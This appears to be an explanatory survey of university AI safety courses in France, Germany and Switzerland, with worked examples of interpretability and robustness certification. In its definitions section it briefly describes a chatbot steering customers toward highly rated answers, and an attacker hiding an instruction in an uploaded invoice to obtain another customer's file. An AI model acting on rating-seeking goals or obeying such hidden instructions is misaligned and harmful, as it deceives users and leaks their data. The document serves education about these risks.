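# AI safety and alignment courses at continental European universities

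## What counts as an AI safety course, and how it enters a European degree

AI safety is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI systems. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Since 2022, a small number of universities in France, Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and neighbouring countries have begun to teach these subjects for credit. Before then, most newcomers learned them from online forums, reading groups and free internet courses. Several university courses still borrow from one of those internet courses, the AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) curriculum.

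### AI safety and its neighbours

A common starting point for defining alignment is the researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its human operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Richard Ngo gave students this definition in 2022 in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. He asked them whether "what H wants" means what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection, and how the definition could cover a group of people who disagree.

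The word "trying" separates alignment from competence. A chatbot that tries to help a customer but gets a sum wrong is aligned but incompetent, while one that steers the customer towards whatever answer earns a five-star rating is misaligned, even if its arithmetic is good. Ngo's curriculum distinguishes two ways in which training can produce a misaligned system. In reward misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing, such as high ratings instead of correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training, and the difference appears only in new situations.

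Alignment does not prevent every problem, because a model that does exactly what its user wants will also help a user who wants to do harm. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that now runs the AISF courses, includes misuse in *Technical AI Safety*, a course for people who want AI to be "aligned, controlled and hard to misuse". Control here means limiting the damage a system can do even if attempts to align it fail.

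Other fields study the same systems with other worries in mind. Suppose that a health insurer runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions, reads the invoices they upload and approves small claims. Specialists from each field might ask:

| Field | A question about the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Does it aim at the correct answer, or at the answer that customers rate highest? |
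| AI safety more broadly | If it begins to approve false claims by the thousand, will staff notice, and can they stop it? |
| Machine-learning security | Can an attacker hide an instruction in an invoice and so obtain another customer's file? |
| AI ethics | Should an insurer let a machine turn down a sick person's claim at all? |
| Trustworthy AI | Can the insurer show that the chatbot handles personal data lawfully, explains its refusals and treats groups of customers equally? |

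"Trustworthy AI" is a term from European policy for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Courses with this title usually cover robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability.

Two courses with "AI safety" in the title may share perhaps half their contents, because the field has no clear boundaries. It overlaps especially with security, since an instruction hidden in an invoice is both an attack and a case of misuse. The catalogue entry for *AI Safety*, a computer science course at the University of Tübingen, lists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), prompt injection (hidden instructions like the one in the invoice) and hallucinations, along with alignment topics such as emergent misalignment and scalable oversight, and also watermarking and copyright. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* was much narrower and dealt mainly with catastrophic risks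 from future AI. On the course's 2024 page, the organisers discouraged applicants who wanted a survey of all AI risks and ethical concerns, or a set of common techniques that ordinary engineers use to make systems safer.

A *dedicated* AI safety course is one that focuses entirely on safety or alignment and lets students earn credit towards a degree. A machine-learning course with one lecture on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err) does not qualify because safety takes up only one week. The AISF course does not qualify because participants receive a certificate from a nonprofit instead of degree credit. Courses on trustworthy AI are harder to classify. Robustness usually counts as safety, but fairness and privacy usually do not, so the decision depends much more on a course's content than on its title.

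### Credits, modules and seminars

Universities across Europe measure student work in credits of the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS), with 60 credits to a year of full-time study. The *ECTS Users' Guide* (2015) puts that year at 1,500 to 1,800 hours in most countries, including lectures, private study and exam preparation, which makes one credit 25 to 30 hours. *ECTS System*, from Austria's ministry BMBWF, gives about 25 hours per credit, while the *ECTS* page of the University of Freiburg's engineering faculty gives 30. A six-credit course should therefore take a student about 150 hours in Austria and 180 in Freiburg.

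Credits measure only time. According to BMBWF, the number of credits gives no information about a course's content or the skills students acquire. A six-credit AI safety course may therefore cover a lot of alignment or very little.

In the official catalogue of a degree programme the unit is usually the module, a block of teaching with its own credits and its own conditions for passing. German states regulate modules in some detail. The Ministerium für Kultur und Wissenschaft's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Näheren der Studienakkreditierung in Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2018), the accreditation decree of Germany's most populous state, lists nine things that a module description should contain at the least:

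- contents and learning goals
- forms of teaching
- prerequisites
- use in this and other degree programmes
- conditions for earning the credits
- number of credits and grading
- how often the university offers the module
- workload
- duration

Tübingen is in a different state, Baden-Württemberg, but its entry for *AI Safety* (ML-4509) follows much the same pattern. The module carries six credits, which the university converts at the upper rate of 30 hours per credit into 180 hours, with 60 in class and 120 of private study. It runs for one semester in English, with a lecture and a tutorial. Students complete a project and sit a closed-book exam. The entry lists five study areas, across several degree programmes, in which the module can count.

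The University of Tübingen's catalogue entry lists the course's frequency as "irregular", and in August 2026 it listed the next planned date as "currently not planned". So a catalogue entry is good evidence that a university has approved a course's contents and credits, but readers need the timetable for the semester in question to find out whether anyone is teaching it.

Modules are compulsory or elective. Students must pass the compulsory ones to graduate, and they choose electives from a list, often under a rule such as "at least eighteen credits from this study area". A new subject is much easier to introduce as an elective, because a new compulsory module has to take its credits from another subject. However, only students who already want the course will take it as an elective, so its evaluations will come only from them.

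In a lecture course, the instructors do most of the talking, and students usually work through exercises and sit an exam. In a German university seminar, a small group of students take turns presenting and discussing papers or book chapters, and the grade typically rests on the talk and a written report. The French use the word "seminar" more loosely, and the Turing Seminar in Paris consists of lectures. A German seminar needs no exam, because under the decree of the Ministerium für Kultur und Wissenschaft, credits depend on successful completion of the module, which does not strictly require an exam. The same decree recommends at least five credits for a module, so a seminar worth two or three will often have to share a module with other teaching.

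An AI safety seminar is easier to set up than a lecture course, which needs someone who can teach the whole field for a semester. The seminar needs a reading list and a staff member responsible for the grades, and the students do much of the remaining work.

### What "accredited" can mean

Accreditation officially means an outside check on quality, and in both Germany and France it applies to something larger than a course. People sometimes call a course "accredited" when they mean that it earns credits.

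The German decree and Sachsen-Anhalt's own decree, in its July 2026 text, both provide for programme accreditation, system accreditation and alternative procedures that a university can agree. Hochschule Bremen explains to its students that outside reviewers, mostly specialised agencies, examine a single degree programme in programme accreditation and the university's whole system of quality control in system accreditation. A university that passes system accreditation may then accredit its own programmes. The Accreditation Council, a national body, makes the decisions. At its December 2025 meeting, it gave five universities the power to accredit their own programmes for eight years. It also dealt with 170 applications for programme accreditation, which covered 410 degree programmes, and turned down two (Akkreditierungsrat, 2025).

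Those numbers do not include single courses. Reviewers assess modules as parts of a programme, checking whether they fit its goals, whether the exams match the modules, and whether a student can finish the programme in the normal time. When a department adds an AI safety elective to an already accredited master's programme, the university usually approves it itself.

France uses a different procedure with a similar result. The state accredits each institution to award a list of national diplomas. The Ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Bulletin officiel spécial n° 3 du 27 août 2026* (2026) contains an accreditation order for Université Paris-Saclay, which includes the engineering and science school ENS Paris-Saclay, with effect from the academic year 2026–27. The lists are coarse. Another order in the same issue, for CY Cergy Paris Université, covers the whole bachelor-level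 degree in computer science in one line, "Informatique", valid from September 2026 to August 2032, and doesn't mention what the university teaches within it. Amue, an agency that French universities share for administrative matters, presented the system in 2013 as a way to reduce paperwork, since an accredited institution could award the diplomas on its list without compiling a file for each.

So an "accredited AI safety course" is, at most, a course whose credits count towards an accredited degree. This is useful because the credits appear on the student's official record and other universities can recognise them, but an agency or ministry may not have looked at the syllabus.

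The same principle is set to apply across Europe. The Bologna Follow-up Group (BFUG), which prepares the meetings of European ministers of higher education, has circulated a draft revised guide for the ministers to adopt in 2027. Under this draft, the *ECTS Users’ Guide 2027* (2025), only institutions that undergo external quality assurance "at institutional or programme level" may award university-level credits. A nonprofit outside that system could not award such credits for its own course, though a university could use the nonprofit's teacher or textbook and award them itself. BFUG also recommends that institutions check whether a learner has reached a course's goals by other means, including outside formal education, and grant credit if so. A student with an AISF certificate might one day get credit this way, if a university were willing to do the checking.

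### The AISF curriculum

The AISF curriculum began as an attempt to solve problems in an informal Cambridge reading group on technical AI safety papers. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the group and later co-founded BlueDot Impact, recounts in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers could not follow and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. The standard advice to beginners at the time was to read everything on a specialist web forum or ask a researcher for a call. Dewi Erwan, another future co-founder, started work on an introductory course with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and a couple of groups tried it. After the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round. The team that had run the early rounds set up BlueDot Impact in 2022 to concentrate on courses.

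Much of the course's value lay in its reading list, which selected a few papers and blog posts for each week from a large, scattered literature and put them in an order that a beginner could follow. Ngo's 2022 version runs for eight weeks, with an optional week on machine learning beforehand and a project at the end. Participants spend about two hours a week on set readings and one exercise, then meet in groups of four to six for an hour and a half with a facilitator, who leads the discussion and does not lecture. They need some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation, but no prior knowledge of machine learning.

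The 2022 course moves from the problem to proposed solutions. It opens with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with skills that carry over to a wide range of tasks, and the reasons for expecting it. It then covers misaligned goals and how they might lead to catastrophe. It goes on to methods for training systems on human feedback and for supervising them on tasks too hard for a person to check directly, a problem known as scalable oversight. The next week covers interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. The last week of readings combines AI governance, careers and agent foundations, which is a mathematical theory of how AI systems relate to their surroundings.

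The organisers have rewritten the course several times since. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) still had a unit on agent foundations, but the 2026 course has none. The 2026 course opens with BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI*, followed by units on training safer models, testing them for dangerous abilities, interpretability, and limiting harm on the assumption that some models will misbehave. A university course that took its reading list from the 2022 version therefore has a rather different set of readings from one that used the 2026 version.

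The courses are also small by university standards. The 2024 version took about five hours a week for twelve weeks, which makes 60 hours, or two credits at the German rate. AI Safety Fundamentals gave a certificate to anyone who attended six of the eight discussion sessions and handed in a project. The 2026 version takes 30 hours, or one credit. A lecturer who wants to build a six-credit module around the 2024 readings has to fill about two thirds of the students' hours with other work, such as programming exercises, a longer project or exam preparation.

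BlueDot Impact lets student societies and other groups run their own versions of its course, and some use the course's name without its reading list. Last summer, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), with its own eight-week curriculum and no work outside the weekly meeting.

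## The Turing Seminar at ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm

The Turing Seminar is a lecture course on the safety of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie) has led it since 2022 at ENS Paris-Saclay, south-west of Paris, and at the school usually called ENS Ulm, on the rue d'Ulm in central Paris. Both are écoles normales supérieures, small and highly selective French state schools that train researchers and teachers.

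### How the course began

The course started as a project of EffiSciences, a French nonprofit founded in January 2022. Its members wanted scientists to work on what they considered the most pressing problems of the century, and they began with AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023, EffiSciences had four employees and about twenty volunteers.

Most of what is known about the first year comes from Dana, Ségerie and Berthet's 2023 review of the AI safety unit. They wrote it as members of EffiSciences and ended it with an appeal for funds, but they were unusually frank about which projects disappointed them.

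Segerie wanted to teach at ENS Paris-Saclay, where he had been a student in the MVA master's programme in 2020–21. According to his CV, he then did research on machine learning for brain imaging and spent a year as chief technology officer of a start-up that built a search engine for scientific papers. He had also been a teaching assistant at MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp in Berkeley, according to his personal page. When he came to the universities, he was a recent graduate with no professorship, but he had experience teaching a subject that hardly anyone in France taught.

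MVA stands for *Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage* (mathematics, vision, learning). The mathematics department of ENS Paris-Saclay has run it since 1996. It has 180 places for the year beginning in September 2026, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning*. It covers only the second year of a master's degree. Students enter after a first master's year in mathematics, computer science or physics, or from the last year of an engineering school. They take courses from mid-September to mid-April and then spend four to six months on a research internship. Dana and colleagues call it France's most prestigious AI programme and expect many of its students to become leading AI researchers, which is why a small nonprofit would want to teach them for two hours a week.

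Arranging the seminar seems to have taken less effort than one might expect. Dana and colleagues advise groups elsewhere that have a capable teacher to send a few emails asking whether a university would accept a course or seminar. They do not say who at the two schools agreed, or what objections came up. They explain that AI ethics already had academic approval in France, so professors could teach it and find support for research. EffiSciences thought that the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety could win the same approval, which would let students enter the field without leaving academia.

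In October 2022, EffiSciences and the student association 42 AI ran a hackathon on robustness, meaning whether a model still works on data that differ from its training data. About 150 students came. A second hackathon on robustness, held remotely with the Collège de France, was part of the assignment for an AI course there. Dana and colleagues thought the two hackathons had cost too much, at about €12,000, for what they achieved, but had made institutions aware of EffiSciences. The group also worked with other researchers to propose a final exam on AI safety in the researchers' own courses, which is an even cheaper way to get the subject into a curriculum.

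The review lists three courses in the first year at "France's top 3 universities", naming the MVA, ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm. ENS Paris-Saclay runs the MVA, so the course was taught at two schools that year.

### What the seminar teaches

EffiSciences started from the AISF curriculum and added a good deal of material on interpretability. The AISF format of home reading and small discussion groups would not have suited a French master's programme, so the Turing Seminar consisted of ten two-hour lectures with, by the review's count, about 1,001 slides. To keep students awake, the teachers put exercises at the end of each part of a lesson and paused some sessions for a ten-minute discussion. Dana and colleagues advise others to do the same, even in an academic course.

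The 2023 course began with a summary of what the best AI systems could do at the time. It then covered threat models, which describe how a system might cause serious harm. It ended with interpretability, first in networks that process images and then in transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Interpretability was the most technical and testable subject in the course, and the closest to what MVA students learn elsewhere. The opening followed much the same order as Ngo's 2022 curriculum, but the Paris course left out his closing week on governance and careers.

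CeSIA, the nonprofit where Segerie now works, describes a later, shorter version of the seminar in *AI Safety Courses*. It was taught for ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay within the MVA. The course had seven two-hour sessions, which cut lecture time from 20 hours to 14, and added a student project. Its teachers used the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook that grew out of the seminar. The entry has no date, but the course had finished by October 2025.

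### Interpretability in a very small transformer

Much interpretability research on transformers concerns *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One well-known type is the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. The network below is tiny and its numbers are only illustrative, but researchers use the same method on real models.

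Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, *Marie*, *Curie* and *met*, and is given the text "Marie Curie met Marie". A sensible guess for the next word is *Curie*, because *Curie* followed *Marie* the first time. The model can make this guess in five steps.

1. **It turns words into numbers.** *Marie* becomes (1, 0, 0), *Curie* becomes (0, 1, 0) and *met* becomes (0, 0, 1). At each of the four positions in the text the model stores the word there, along with a second list of three numbers, all zero for now, which serves as a space for notes.
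2. **A first attention head writes the notes.** At every position it copies in the word one place to the left. Position 2 now holds the word *Curie* and the note "previous word: *Marie*".
3. **A second head looks for a match.** It works at position 4, where the model has to make its prediction. It compares the word there, *Marie*, with the note at every position by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The answer is 1 where the note is *Marie* and 0 everywhere else.
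4. **The head turns the matches into weights.** It multiplies each match by 4, a number that sets how sharply it focuses and that a real network would learn in training. Then it raises *e* to each result and divides by the total. Since *e*⁴ is about 54.6 and *e*⁰ is 1, position 2 gets 54.6 / 57.6, or 0.948, and the other three get 0.017 each.
5. **It copies the words in those proportions.** The mixture is 0.948 *Curie*, 0.035 *Marie* (from positions 1 and 4) and 0.017 *met*. The model multiplies these by 5 and applies the same exponential formula again, which gives *Curie* a probability of 98%.

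| Position | Word | Note (previous word) | Match with *Marie* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | Curie | Marie | 1 | 0.948 |
| 3 | met | Curie | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Marie | met | 0 | 0.017 |

A researcher who opens a trained model finds only numbers, without labels such as "previous word". She might notice that position 4 gives nearly all its weight to position 2 and guess what the head does. But a large weight shows only which position the head read from, so she still has to check whether the information at position 2 caused the prediction.

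She can check with *activation patching*, which means running the model on two texts and copying one internal value from the first run into the second. She runs the model on the original text first and saves all its internal values. For the second text, she changes one word to get "met Curie met Marie", which is bad English but removes the pattern. The note at position 2 now reads *met*, so nothing matches *Marie*, every position gets a weight of 0.25, and the probability of *Curie* falls from 98% to 18%.

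She then runs the changed text again, replacing only the note at position 2 with the one she saved. The probability of *Curie* goes back up to 98%. As a control, she runs it once more and instead restores the value for *Marie* at position 1, after the first head has finished. *Curie* stays at 18%. The model's prediction therefore depends on the note, and the first word matters only because the first head used it to produce that note.

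In a real model this is much harder. Each position holds thousands of numbers, the "notes" are stored in the same list as everything else, and several heads may do the same job, so switching one off changes almost nothing. Finding one mechanism also reveals little about whether the whole model is pursuing the goal its developers intended, which is the question alignment researchers care about most.

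Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that traces mechanisms inside models, still has a great advantage for a university because a lecturer can check a student's explanation of an attention head by running an experiment. A threat model is much harder to grade. Dana and colleagues took the seminar as proof that the subject was scientifically mature enough to teach.

### The module in 2026–27

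The seminar's official name now includes AI safety. The full module list on the French programme page for Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage* gives the title as *Séminaire Turing – Sûreté et interprétabilité des IA à usage général* ("safety and interpretability of general-purpose AI"). Segerie uses the subtitle "An introduction to AGI Safety" on his personal page.

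The module carries 2.5 credits and has 12 hours of lectures, taught in French in the first semester. If sessions still last the usual two hours, there are six of them, compared with seven in CeSIA's description and ten in 2023. At 25 to 30 hours of work per credit, the module should take a student 63 to 75 hours, more than 50 of them outside lectures.

Most of the sixty-odd modules on the list carry five credits, but the seminar counts for half that. The internship takes 20 of the year's 60 credits, which leaves room for about eight five-credit modules. Paris-Saclay labels the seminar a "Module Opening", as it does *Regulating AI* and a module on AI and the environment, so it seems to belong to a group of short courses that broaden the degree beyond its mathematical core.

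*Regulating AI* has 12 hours of lectures on AI governance, including the EU AI Act. *Responsible machine learning* has 10 hours on principles such as fairness, accountability and transparency, and Segerie has helped assess its student groups on their technical safety projects. A student who took all three courses would earn 7.5 credits for 34 hours of lectures, more than many universities offer on the social and safety problems of AI combined.

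The entry for the Turing Seminar has no syllabus, reading list or number of students. It lists the assessment as *évaluation continue non intégrale*, roughly "continuous assessment in part". This label is not very informative, because nearly every module on the list has it, including one on the theory of deep learning in which a final exam makes up 90% of the grade. The best evidence of what students have to do is still the project mentioned in CeSIA's description.

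The MVA course is probably running in autumn 2026. The module list appears with application dates of May and June 2026, and the programme was due to start on 21 September 2026. However, the list doesn't give an academic year, and a university can keep a course in its catalogue without teaching it, as the Tübingen catalogue shows. In his 2026 CV, Segerie describes himself as head teacher at both schools from 2022 to the present. For ENS Ulm, the CV is the only recent evidence. The lectures are available on YouTube, in French.

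### What became of the first students

EffiSciences wanted its programmes to bring people into AI safety work, and Dana and colleagues judged them all by that aim. Forty students attended the Turing Seminar in its first year. Five wanted to build their skills further, and two were going to teach the course the following year. Over the same period, EffiSciences ran two ten-day residential bootcamps called ML4Good, which combined programming with evening talks on AI safety. Of their 36 participants, 16 were by then "highly involved" in the field.

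| Programme | People | Outcome that EffiSciences counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, two bootcamps | 36 | Highly involved in AI safety | 16 | 44% |
| Turing Seminar | 40 | Looking to build up their skills | 5 | 12.5% |
| Turing Seminar | 40 | Going to teach the course next year | 2 | 5% |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | Highly involved | 3 | 2% |
| Introductory talks | 250 | Still in contact | about 10 | 4% |

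If the two future teachers are not among the five, the seminar's combined rate is 17.5%. Either way, the bootcamps' rate is much higher, and small sample sizes alone do not explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 26% for the seminar, counting only the five students, and about 30% to 60% for the bootcamps.

But the bootcamp and seminar participants were different before either programme began. The bootcamp took people who were prepared to give up ten days for AI safety. EffiSciences' call for participants, *ML for Good*, invites people who want to make AI beneficial for humanity to join twenty others with the same interests and motivations. The seminar drew on master's students choosing courses for credit, some of whom may have chosen it because it fitted their timetable.

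How much this matters depends on how many people had already made up their minds when they arrived, which nobody recorded. If 12 of the 36 bootcamp participants were going to work on AI safety anyway, the camps changed the plans of 4 of the other 24 (17%), and their lead over the seminar nearly disappears. If only two had already decided, the camps changed the plans of 14 of the other 34 (41%) and were much better than the seminar. A fair test would need a comparison group, such as applicants whom EffiSciences turned away because the camp was full.

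The outcomes also differ. EffiSciences counted people as "highly engaged" if they were convinced of the problem and already doing something about it, such as studying, writing blog posts, facilitating a course, doing an internship or working on policy. The seminar's five students were "looking to upskill", which describes a plan rather than something they were already doing. The review has no data on what any of the 40 learned, which a university would normally want to know about a course.

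EffiSciences also did the counting itself, from its own knowledge of the people involved. It tried to correct for those who would have entered the field anyway by estimating how much full-time work on AI safety each programme had caused, which it called "counterfactual full-time equivalent". By this measure, the two bootcamps produced 7.4 full-time people, less than half the headline figure of 16. The correction is useful, but it relies on the organisers' guess about what their own participants would have done without them. The total across all programmes, 43 engaged people equivalent to 23 working full-time, also appears to include EffiSciences' own founders and volunteers, who have their own row in the calculation.

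A bootcamp had about seven hours of technical sessions a day in its first days, with more in the evenings, while the seminar had 20 hours of lectures over a semester. Bootcamp participants also lived together in a rented house. Dana and colleagues thought that much of the benefit came from persuading people that they could do meaningful work within two years. The camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each participant who became highly involved, without adjusting for those who would have done so anyway.

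Dana and colleagues concluded that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". They blamed this partly on a shortage of internships, since many of the best students wanted one in France and could find nothing relevant to AI safety. This is a serious obstacle because every MVA student must complete a research internship of at least four months and score more than 10 out of 20 on it to graduate. The internship must be on a subject related to the programme and approved by one of its teachers. A student who became interested in alignment in November had to find a supervisor by spring, in a country with hardly any in the field. Meanwhile, the programme reports that companies and laboratories offer many more internships and doctoral places each year than its students can fill, so students had plenty of alternatives to AI safety.

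The review still concluded that the seminar was worth running, because it gave EffiSciences credibility and a relationship with the universities that would make later collaboration easier. This has mostly proved true. The course has kept its place at ENS Paris-Saclay, and around the turn of 2025 CeSIA reported that it was helping the school produce an open online course. It is harder to tell whether the seminar changed how its students think. As far as the review shows, most of the 40 went on to other work in machine learning. After 20 hours studying how AI systems can fail, those who build such systems may still affect AI safety without being counted as "highly involved".

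### Was it the first in the European Union?

Segerie states in his CV that he created the first university-accredited course on general-purpose AI safety in the EU. AI-Phi, a discussion group, repeated the claim almost word for word in a biography for one of his talks. CeSIA was more careful when it introduced itself on an online forum shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It called its courses the first and only accredited ones in France, with the footnote "and in the European Union?" It also described the course as the first in continental Europe since 2022, again with a question mark.

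The later, more confident version comes with no new evidence. Neither the CV nor the announcement mentions a survey of European courses, and the biography is not independent confirmation because it is probably based on information from Segerie himself.

The claim also depends on how one reads its terms. The MVA module is plainly "accredited", since it counts towards an accredited degree. "General-purpose AI" is more restrictive, because it rules out courses on the reliability of narrower systems. An English speaker could easily translate the title of *Sécurité de l'IA*, a course at the engineering school CentraleSupélec, as "AI safety", but in 2024–25 it covered the use of AI in cybersecurity and attacks on neural networks. Université Paris Dauphine's *Topics in trustworthy machine learning*, whose title suggests a neighbouring subject, carried four credits in 2023–24, with 24 hours of lectures.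 Neither listing is early enough to overturn the claim, and the CentraleSupélec course would not qualify on content anyway.

The claim in Segerie's CV is limited to the EU, which excludes Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so a course in Zurich or Cambridge cannot disprove it. CeSIA's version is harder to defend because it refers to "continental Europe", which includes Switzerland.

The claim that the Turing Seminar was the first course of its kind in the EU would be false if any EU university had offered a course for credit before autumn 2022 that dealt mainly with alignment or the risks of very capable AI. Even a seminar with twelve students would count, and one that ran for a single semester could leave almost no trace once the department updated its website. The fact that nobody has publicly named an earlier course is therefore weak evidence that none existed. The claim is fairly convincing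 for France, where CeSIA knows the universities well. For the EU as a whole it is plausible but unverified, and the evidence supports only "one of the first".

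## Reliable and trustworthy AI at ETH Zurich and other Swiss universities

Since 2017, ETH Zurich has taught a course on how neural networks fail. It predates the Turing Seminar in Paris by five years, but has never had "AI safety" in its title. The group that teaches it has other classes that are largely about making software correct, and about a third of the course teaches students to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. People disagree about whether this counts as teaching AI safety or alignment, so the number of Swiss courses to describe depends on the definition used.

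### Reliable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab in ETH's computer science department runs the course for graduate students. The lab's first listed edition, in autumn 2017, was called *Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* and combined the analysis of neural networks with program synthesis (software that writes software) and probabilistic programming. The lab replaced "Interpretable" with "Trustworthy" in 2021, and by 2023 it described the subject as the "robustness, privacy, and fairness of machine learning".

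For autumn 2025, ETH Zurich scheduled thirteen lectures between 17 September and 10 December. The autumn 2024 edition at ETH Zurich also had thirteen, but the lab divided them differently:

| Subject | Lectures in 2024 | Lectures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks on neural networks, and proofs and training methods that resist them | 6 | 5 |
| Privacy in ordinary machine learning | 2 | 2 |
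| Fairness | 2 | 0 |
| Regulation and governance | 1 | 1 |
| Language models and agents | 1 | 4 |

ETH Zurich added language models to the course late. In 2023, the last lecture, on 20 December, gave an overview of research on them, including safety and privacy. In 2024, they were again left to the last lecture, which had no exercise sheet. The exam resembles the exercises, so students that year had little reason to revise the subject. In 2025, there were lectures on attacks and defences, on privacy and the security of AI agents, on watermarks, and on evaluation. LatticeFlow, a company that the SRI Lab says grew out of its research, gave the governance lecture.

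Students need a good grounding in linear algebra, analysis, probability and machine learning. They receive a weekly exercise sheet, and a teaching assistant works through some of the answers in an optional session. In late October they start a group project in Python and PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, in which they build a system using methods from the lectures. The course ends with an exam, and the student association keeps a collection of past exams. The lab's course page does not list the credits or the project's share of the grade.

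Autumn 2025 is the last confirmed edition. The lab has taught the course every autumn since 2017, so a 2026 edition is likely.

### Proving that a network is robust

Testing can find adversarial examples but can't show that none exist, because even a small image has more possible alterations than anyone could try. A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no alteration within a stated range produces an adversarial example. ETH devotes four lectures to certificates, and a very small network is enough to show how they work.

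Suppose that a camera system reduces each picture to two brightness values, x1 and x2. For one picture these are 0.5 and 0.2. Dirt on the lens, or an attacker, might change each value by up to 0.1, so x1 can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The network then calculates:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- output = h1 − h2

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The system reports a stop sign if the output is above 0.1. For the original picture, h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.3, so the output is 0.4. The task is to prove that the output stays above 0.1 for every picture in the range.

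The simplest method, which the ETH schedule calls "Box", follows the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity through the network.

1. x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9. It is always positive, so h1 has the same range.
2. x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and so does h2.
3. The output lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The lower limit is 0, which is below 0.1, so the proof fails. The failure comes from the interval method rather than the network, because the method ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same x1. An output of 0 would require h1 to be at its smallest, which needs x1 = 0.4, while h2 is at its largest, which needs x1 = 0.6, and one picture can't have both values.

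A better method keeps the formulas and puts in the numbers at the end. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so they change nothing, and the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Since x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output is between 0.2 and 0.6, which is always above 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

An attack searches for an input that makes the output as low as possible. Here, reducing x2 lowers the output fastest, and the attacker gets the output down to 0.2. This exactly matches the proof, which shows that the output can't go below 0.2. With larger networks, there is usually a gap between the lowest output an attacker has found and the lower bound a verifier can prove.

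### What happens when a ReLU might switch off

In that example the ReLUs were easy to handle because their inputs were never negative. If x1 can fall as low as 0.2, then x1 − x2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, and the second ReLU will output 0 for some pictures, so one formula no longer covers the whole range.

DeepPoly, which ETH taught in both years, deals with this by drawing straight lines above and below the ReLU's bent graph. The upper line joins the graph's points (−0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so h2 ≤ (5/6) × (x1 − x2 + 0.1). Putting this into the output gives a lower limit of (1/6)·x1 + (11/6)·x2 − 1/12, which is smallest, at about 0.133, when x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.1. This proves that the output stays above 0.1, but it wouldn't be enough for a threshold of 0.15.

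Branch and bound, another of the ETH topics, splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the output is 2·x2 as before, so it is at least 0.2. If x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the output is x1 + x2. Since x1 is at least 0.2, x2 is then above 0.2 and the output is above 0.4. The output is therefore at least 0.2 everywhere.

| Method, with x1 between 0.2 and 0.6 | Lower limit | Proves output above 0.1? | Proves output above 0.15? |
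|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | No | No |
| Straight lines around the ReLU | 0.133 | Yes | No |
| Splitting into two cases | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

More precise methods need more computation. Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 50 of them can produce about 1.1 quadrillion. Good software rules out most cases early, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a general technique for problems with yes-or-no choices, can do the search. Even so, exact proofs become impractical long before a network reaches the size of a modern language model. Certified training instead trains the network so that proofs needing little computation work on it, though this usually makes the network less accurate.

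### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't use the network's internals. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, and the original network may still make mistakes on its own.

The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer can't change as long as the input moves by less than

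R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, the network answers "stop sign" for 90% of the noisy copies and "speed limit" for the other 10%. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. When there are only two answers, or when all the remaining votes go to the runner-up, the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁), which gives these values:

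| Share of votes for the top answer | Radius with σ = 0.25 | Radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |

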